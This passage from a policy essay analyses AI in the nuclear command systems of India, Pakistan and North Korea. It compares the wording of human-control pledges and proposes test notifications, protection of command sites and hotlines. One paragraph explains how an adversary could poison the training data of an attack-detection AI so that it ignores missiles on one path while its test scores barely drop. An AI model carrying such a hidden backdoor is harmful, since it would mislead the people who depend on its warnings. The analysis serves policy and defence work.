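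Pakistan has used stronger language about military AI in general. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that applications "without meaningful human control" should be prohibited, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). In another statement that year, Pakistan warned that AI could speed up decisions "beyond human control". Neither statement makes a commitment about Pakistan's own nuclear command, and RSIS's summary of Pakistan's explanation of vote mentions none.

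North Korea's position is less clear. Its 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, which is a form of human control. But the same law provides for an "automatic" strike, and no known North Korean statement rules out giving that control to a machine.

The wording of a promise of human control determines how much it rules out. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is close to India's position. France and the United Kingdom promise human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The table applies these wordings to arrangements that India, Pakistan or North Korea might adopt.

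| Arrangement | Humans take the decision (India; China and the United States) | Humans also control what informs and executes it (France and the United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| AI summarises field reports for the leader | Allowed | Allowed if people can check the summary |
| A computer recommends a strike and the leader approves it | Allowed | Depends on whether people can check the evidence |
| An officer decides whether to carry out a dead leader's plan | Allowed | Allowed |
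| A timer releases launch codes to officers, who then decide | Allowed | Doubtful |
| A timer or sensors fire the missile | Forbidden, unless switching the system on counts as the decision | Forbidden |

The exception in the last row is a weakness because Kim could switch on an automatic launcher at the start of a war and claim that a human had made the decision. Resolution 80/23 is harder to evade because the Assembly demanded control and oversight of the whole command system, but it did not define either term. Switzerland complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons or say clearly how follow-up work should proceed.

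The narrow wording also leaves out staff work, so India could use AI to prepare the prime minister's briefings without contradicting what it told the committee.

### The argument that AI inside nuclear command is the danger

The RSIS analysis warns that an enemy could tamper with a program's training data so that it ignored certain threats, and that the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. It also raises the more familiar worries about scarce training data, hurried decisions and too much trust in machines.

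Ordinary testing may not reveal that an enemy has tampered with a program that detects attacks. Suppose the program detects 99 per cent of simulated attacks, and an enemy teaches it to ignore missiles on one unusual path. If one test in 1,000 uses that path, the program's score falls only to 98.9 per cent. The engineers could easily miss the change, and the enemy would know which path to use.

Afzal and Khan also see haste and misplaced trust as risks in South Asia. Patil and Rawat add in a 2026 *ORF* article that less human oversight and faster decisions could cause leaders to misread each other.

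The best evidence for this group's view is that a high share of the alarms in any search for rare events are false. This is a good reason to be careful with AI in nuclear warning, but it doesn't show that India, Pakistan or North Korea will adopt it. None of these writers shows that any of the three has already done so, and most of the argument would apply equally to Britain or China.

### The argument that conventional AI is the danger

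Other writers think AI can make nuclear war more likely without entering a nuclear command system. Khan argues that AI only has to make a state doubt that its weapons would survive an attack. Much the same argument had already appeared in Topychkanov's 2020 volume for SIPRI. Pakistan made a similar point in a UN debate, saying that new military technologies without human control could raise nuclear risks and provoke "asymmetric responses". It did not explain the phrase, but for a country with weaker conventional forces, such responses could include moving nuclear weapons sooner.

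This argument has gained the most evidence since 2020. Topychkanov's volume was largely about what AI might do, but by 2026 India had used AI to help choose targets in a war. Over the same six years, very little evidence appeared of AI in any of the three nuclear command systems.

Evidence that India has better conventional AI does not show that Pakistan has changed its nuclear plans because of it. Accurate missiles near a nuclear headquarters would frighten Pakistan's leaders even if people had chosen every target without AI. Showing that AI made a difference would require evidence of a Pakistani decision, such as dispersing launchers earlier, that resulted from a belief about Indian software. No such decision is publicly known. South Korea's Kill Chain poses the same problem, since Kim had reason to fear a strike on his launchers long before software could help find them.

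Pakistani officials have an interest in this version of the argument because it directs attention to India's larger conventional forces. India has an equal interest in limiting the debate to nuclear command, where it can point to political control and its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The argument could still be right. Fetter and Sankaran, who have no obvious stake in the India–Pakistan dispute, also think that fear of being tracked could lead states to disperse their launchers early.

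### The argument that the danger is overstated

Patil and Rawat see "little indication" that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term. Their reasons are that political leaders guard their control over nuclear weapons and that India's defence AI is at an early stage. The first reason also applies to Pakistan and North Korea, because leaders who have spent years keeping rivals away from nuclear weapons are unlikely to give a program control over them.

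This fits the public record, though the two authors cite no official or document for it. They also argue that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" and should upgrade its command network so that it can survive an attack. The upgrade could bring AI into support tasks even if no Indian leader wanted an automated launch. For comparison, they reproduce a table by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network on how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command. Sources from all three countries describe uses for AI in early warning. The table doesn't cover India, Pakistan or North Korea, on which much less information is available.

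Switzerland raised a different concern about exaggeration when it abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical flaws, which the full Assembly kept by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. The Swiss delegate thought the wording mixed up general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The objection is fair for a state that stores its warheads separately, because an error would have to mislead people for hours while they prepared a weapon, but it is weaker for a canisterised missile with its warhead fitted.

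Interviews give this group some support. Smith and Bernstein's interviews mostly cast doubt on a sensor-triggered launch system for North Korea, and McClafferty's suggested that escalation in May 2025 was deliberate. But neither study was chiefly about AI, and former officials have some reason to remember a crisis as better controlled than it was. A war game in which Indian and Pakistani officers had to handle AI warnings, some of them false, would be more useful than either study.

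South Korean specialists tend to worry instead about what officers or machines would do under North Korea's law if Kim were killed. Lee Sangkyu expects the North to attempt a Perimeter-like system. He may be right, but he works at a defence institute in a country that openly plans to kill Kim in a war.

The sceptics are right about what the public record shows today. The warning about conventional AI deserves more immediate attention in South Asia than the warning about AI inside nuclear command, because India already uses conventional AI systems and Pakistan can see some of the results. The warning about nuclear command would become much more urgent if any of the three countries kept more warheads ready to fire.

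### Giving notice of missile tests

The Assembly did not name any confidence-building measures, but India and Pakistan already have some they could extend. Under a 2005 agreement, each gives the other at least three days' notice before testing a ballistic missile. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles or interceptors, although a radar crew or a computer could mistake either for an attack.

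Wider advance notice of missile tests would remove many false alarms, but each remaining alarm would be more likely to be a real attack. Suppose Pakistan's radars detect 20 unannounced Indian tests a year and one other harmless object that looks like a missile, and that a real attack comes once in 20 years. An unexplained track would then have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being an attack. If India announced all its tests, Pakistan would have one false alarm a year instead of 21, but the chance that an unexplained track was an attack would rise to about 5 per cent. Wider notice would still be worthwhile, provided that officers and programmers don't assume that anything unannounced is hostile.

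Each side could check most of this for itself. Radars would detect many unannounced tests, and a state normally has to warn aircraft and ships to stay away from a test area. A computer could sensibly compare radar tracks with a list of notices. It should check the missile's course as well as its launch time, because an attacker could announce a test as cover for a strike.

Advance notice of missile tests would not have prevented the confusion of March 2022, because the BrahMos launch was accidental. A 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents does not clearly cover such a launch either, because the missile carried no nuclear warhead. India and Pakistan could close this gap by promising to tell each other about any missile that is launched by accident or strays off course.

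### Keeping attacks away from command sites

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these every January since 1992. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, but it was not written to cover military headquarters.

Extending the promise to nuclear headquarters could prevent a repeat of the May 2025 scare over Nur Khan, the air base near Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division (SPD). The promise would also have to cover the surrounding area, because observers cannot tell a missile's exact target from its track until very late in its flight. A 2 km radius around SPD's offices would include at least part of the base.

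India would object that this gave Pakistan a protected airfield during a war. Pakistan could meet the objection by moving its nuclear headquarters away from the base, or by agreeing not to fly combat missions from it. Moving the headquarters would be expensive, and India could not be sure from satellite pictures that the important staff had left. India could use radar to check, at least roughly, whether Pakistan was flying combat missions from the base.

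Neither side would want to list its secret bunkers, so they could limit the promise to headquarters whose locations are already public. That would reveal nothing new, but it would leave the reserve command posts unprotected. Such a promise would do little to stop a government that had decided on a decapitation strike. It might stop one that wanted to hit an airfield and didn't realise that people in the headquarters next door could mistake the attack for a decapitation strike. Both sides would know within minutes if either had broken the promise.

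A similar arrangement in Korea is much less likely. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies partly on threatening to destroy the North's command bunkers. It might agree not to attack them in a limited clash, but North Korea would have to believe that the South could tell when a clash was no longer limited.

### A joint promise of human control

India and Pakistan could jointly promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons. India has already said so, and Pakistan would only need to apply to itself a principle it recommends to all other countries. India might want China to join, since India's nuclear forces also face China. China has already accepted almost the same wording with the United States.

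The promise would be easy to make but would change very little, because it would not require either country to give up anything it is known to have. A more useful version would forbid particular arrangements, for example by barring any timer, sensor or program from releasing a launch code or sending a launch order. It could also require at least one person with access to the original data to confirm any warning of attack before it reaches the prime minister. This check would address the staff-work problem, which the narrow promise leaves out.

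Inspectors could not check either version directly, because they would need access to some of the most secret software in the country, and the owner could change it the day after they left. Storing warheads apart from missiles is a better safeguard, since a computer cannot fire a warhead that is still in a bunker. Outsiders can check that only partly, and even specialists such as Kristensen and Korda are uncertain whether India has armed a submarine.

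A promise that can't be verified can still have some effect at home. An Indian engineer ordered to connect a timer to a launch system could cite it, as could a member of parliament, but nobody in North Korea could safely do so. Kim would also lose some deterrence if he explained that "automatically" only meant that officers would follow their orders, so he has little reason to sign.

### Hotlines

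A hotline could prevent an accident from becoming a war only if somebody used it very quickly. If India is right that the BrahMos took off near Ambala, the missile flew for about six minutes before it crossed the border. A call from an Indian duty officer two minutes after launch would have given Pakistan about four minutes' notice. If a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory took five minutes to reach its target, the same call would leave three minutes before impact.

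The duty officer would need permission to report an accident without first asking a general or a minister. Better equipment would not have helped in 2022, when India apparently never used the military hotline, or in May 2025, when India did not answer a Pakistani call.

Pakistan would also have to believe the caller, because a real attacker could claim that the missile was an accident. India could make the claim more convincing by giving the missile's course and inviting Pakistan to shoot it down. The claim would also be more believable if India had launched one missile rather than 20. Since software can now imitate voices, the two officers would also need codes exchanged in advance.

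Automation could help here without controlling any weapon. If a missile launched unexpectedly, a computer at the base could send the other country a standard message with the time and direction while the crew was still working out what had gone wrong. The message should only alert the other side's officers. If their computers automatically cancelled an alarm on receiving the message, an attacker could send the same message with every missile.

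Regular test calls can show that a hotline works, but not that anyone will answer truthfully in a crisis. North Korea stopped answering even South Korea's routine calls in April 2023.
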